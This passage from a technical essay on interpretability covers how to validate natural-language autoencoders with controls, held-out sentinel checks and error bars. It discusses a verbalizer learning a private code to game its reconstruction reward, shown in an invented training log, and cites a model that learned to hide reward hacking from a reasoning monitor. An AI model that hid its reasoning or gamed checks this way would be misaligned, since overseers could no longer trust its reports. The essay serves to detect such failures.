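The other passage has to be unrelated. Dingeto first built this kind of control by pairing each item in his dataset with the next one. A probe that should have scored zero scored 0.163, because neighbouring items often came from the same document and shared details. Pairing each item with the one half the dataset away brought the score back to chance.

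The most demanding version is to train a new NLA on the activations of a randomised target model, with a verbalizer that starts from a trained model so it can write. If its explanations still name the topic and quote the last word, those abilities don't depend on anything the target model has learned. This would help separate restating the prompt from reading the model's own conclusions. Each repetition takes a full training run, so few researchers could run the 20 needed for a p-value, but even one would give a useful baseline for FVE.

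None of these controls can detect a private code, because the code carries real information about the activation and so beats any random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for the artefacts these controls do catch "a low bar". The harder problem is that incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well.

In its simplest example, nodes A and B both copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. Three explanations fit the normal outputs equally well: only A affects the output, only B does, or both do. Collecting more normal outputs can't distinguish them. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which rules out "only B", and the same test on B rules out "only A".

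Checks on an NLA add up in the same way, by asking different questions, whereas five kinds of paraphrase are little better than one.

### When a check becomes a target

A sentinel check is a measurement that researchers leave out of the reward and whose correct result they know in advance. Its result should change when the reconstruction score no longer measures what it did before. In ordinary training, passing the check does not itself raise the verbalizer's reward, so if more of the names in its output match the source, it has probably become better at reading names.

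Once the reward includes the share of matching names, that share may rise only because the verbalizer has learned to leave out uncertain names. Dingeto cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its reward hacking instead of becoming honest.

Dingeto's stress test, in which an adversary replaces true words with false ones, shows that the probe withstands little adversarial pressure. One adversary chooses false words that keep the reconstruction score high, and he also tried a weaker and a stronger one. The table gives the probe's AUROC against each.

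| How the adversary chooses the false word | Ordinary Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M trained with RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.729 | 0.993 |
| To keep the reconstruction score high | 0.508 | 0.952 |
| To fool the probe, at a small cost in reconstruction | 0.242 | 0.909 |

On the ordinary model, the probe was already a mediocre check, and against an adversary that could see its output, it rated most false words above true ones. The adversary degraded the better probe on the RECAP model much less. This test involved no training, and the adversary could choose from only a few dozen words. Training can degrade the check further, because it can also teach the verbalizer to write text that exploits the probe's mistakes.

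Choosing a checkpoint applies the same pressure more weakly. Suppose a check's score is C = T + E, where T is the quality that matters and E is the check's error. If T and E are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across four checkpoints, the highest C will be about one standard deviation above average. Only half of that gain comes from T, and the rest is luck in E that will disappear when someone measures the checkpoint again.

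For each run, Lek and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest usefulness score among the last few, so their usefulness scores are probably slightly too high. They did this for both kinds of training, so the comparison is still roughly fair. They didn't use the share of unsupported claims to pick checkpoints, so this selection biases those figures only if that share varies with usefulness.

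The reward exerts far more optimization pressure than choosing a checkpoint does. Bazzani and Mossing trained their baseline NLA for 500 iterations with a batch size of 256, so the reward scored at least 128,000 explanations, whereas choosing one of five checkpoints uses a check only five times. Using some checks to decide when to stop training is therefore reasonable, but their values at the chosen checkpoint shouldn't be the final evidence that the NLA works.

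### Holding checks back

These rules would keep some of the evidence independent:

1. Before training, assign each check to one of three uses: part of the reward, a signal for when to stop, or a final test to run once on the finished NLA.
2. Make the final test a different kind of measurement. New passages alone aren't enough, because a verbalizer that has learned to exploit a judge's weakness will exploit it on new passages too.
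3. Fix the judge's instructions, the thresholds and the expected result before comparing runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adjusted the grader for their auditing experiment until it agreed with people on 22 reports, then left it unchanged for all runs.
4. Set thresholds on separate data. When Dingeto did this for the probe on the RECAP model, it caught 88% of the highest-scoring false words, compared with 86% when he had set the threshold on the test data, so the original figure hadn't been inflated.
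5. If a final test leads to a change in the training recipe, replace it before testing the new version. A researcher who keeps changing the recipe until the test passes is optimising for the test, even if no reward includes it.

Tests that a program can regenerate are the easiest to keep out of training. The program can insert new random values for details that an activation can't contain, and a researcher can fine-tune new models to keep new secret words. These changes prevent the verbalizer from memorising the answers, but it can still learn broader habits, such as never naming a number, so the researcher also needs to count how often it gives an answer.

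### The error bar on a 2% rate

Many of these checks produce small percentages, and their random error can be large compared with the changes that matter. Suppose 30 of 1,500 claims are grounded, which is 2%. If the claims are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,500) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percentage points either way. A change from 2.0% to 2.5% between two checkpoints would be well within the noise.

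Claims from one explanation are not independent. They describe the same activation, and the same reconstructor scores them against the same surrounding text. If the activation happens to hold many details, several claims may be grounded together. If the explanation repeats itself, several may look ungrounded together. With m claims per explanation and a correlation of ρ between them, the margin of error grows by a factor of

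√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 300 explanations with five claims each, a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same explanation widens the margin of error from 0.7 to about 0.95 points, and a correlation of 0.5 widens it to about 1.2. If all five claims always got the same verdict, the 1,500 claims would give only as much information as 300 independent ones, and the margin would be about 1.6 points.

Dingeto's interval for his 2.1% rate is 1.5–2.9%, about as wide as it would be for 1,517 independent claims. Either the claims in his explanations were almost uncorrelated, or he resampled individual claims, in which case the interval is probably too narrow. Resampling whole explanations is safer, or whole documents if several activations come from the same document.

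A wider interval still accounts only for random error. Flips may have missed many grounded claims in his audit, and checking more claims wouldn't correct that.

### An invented training log

The numbers in this log are invented. A researcher trains an NLA and measures four sentinels at five checkpoints, using the same passages each time. For one sentinel, a program adds a random lottery number to 1,000 passages after the point where the researcher reads the activation. This sentinel is the share of explanations in which the reconstruction depends on the number the verbalizer gives. The target model's guess is nearly the same in every passage, so this share should stay near zero.

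| Update | FVE | FVE with an independent reconstructor | Grounded lottery numbers | Hard-negative separation | Claims supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.5% | 0.8 nats | 30% |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.6% | 1.7 nats | 31% |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.8% | 1.9 nats | 30% |
| 800 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 3.9% | 1.9 nats | 25% |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 9.2% | 1.8 nats | 19% |

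Before training, the researcher decided to stop once two sentinels had worsened by more than their margins of error, and to keep the previous checkpoint. By this rule, the researcher should stop at update 800 and keep the NLA from update 400.

Up to update 400, both reconstructors improve and the explanations get better at separating similar passages. The changes in the other two sentinels are within the noise. At update 800, FVE with the independent reconstructor has fallen by 0.04, well beyond the margin of about 0.01. Grounded lottery numbers have risen from 8 to 39 in 1,000, which is also far beyond chance.

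The fall in supported claims is less certain. If each figure comes from 1,500 claims in 300 explanations, with a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same explanation, the margin on the difference between two checkpoints is about 4 points. The observed 5-point fall would then be weak evidence by itself.

Judged by FVE alone, update 1,600 is better than update 400, because its remaining error is about a third smaller. Hard-negative separation wouldn't give a clear warning, because the explanations still distinguish similar passages about as well as before.

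The pattern suggests a private code, because the pair's own reconstructor depends on lottery numbers that the activation can't contain. A change in the verbalizer's style could explain why the independent reconstructor did worse, but it wouldn't explain that dependence. If supported claims had fallen while the independent reconstructor kept improving and the lottery numbers stayed ungrounded, near misses and filler would be more likely, and the explanations might still be safe to read for their themes.

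The researcher has now used all four sentinels to choose the checkpoint, so the NLA from update 400 needs a test that played no part in the choice. One option is to apply the NLA to copies of the target model that keep different secret words, using identical prompts. If it fails, the researcher shouldn't run the same test on the other checkpoints until one passes, because a lucky pass is much more likely in five attempts than in one.
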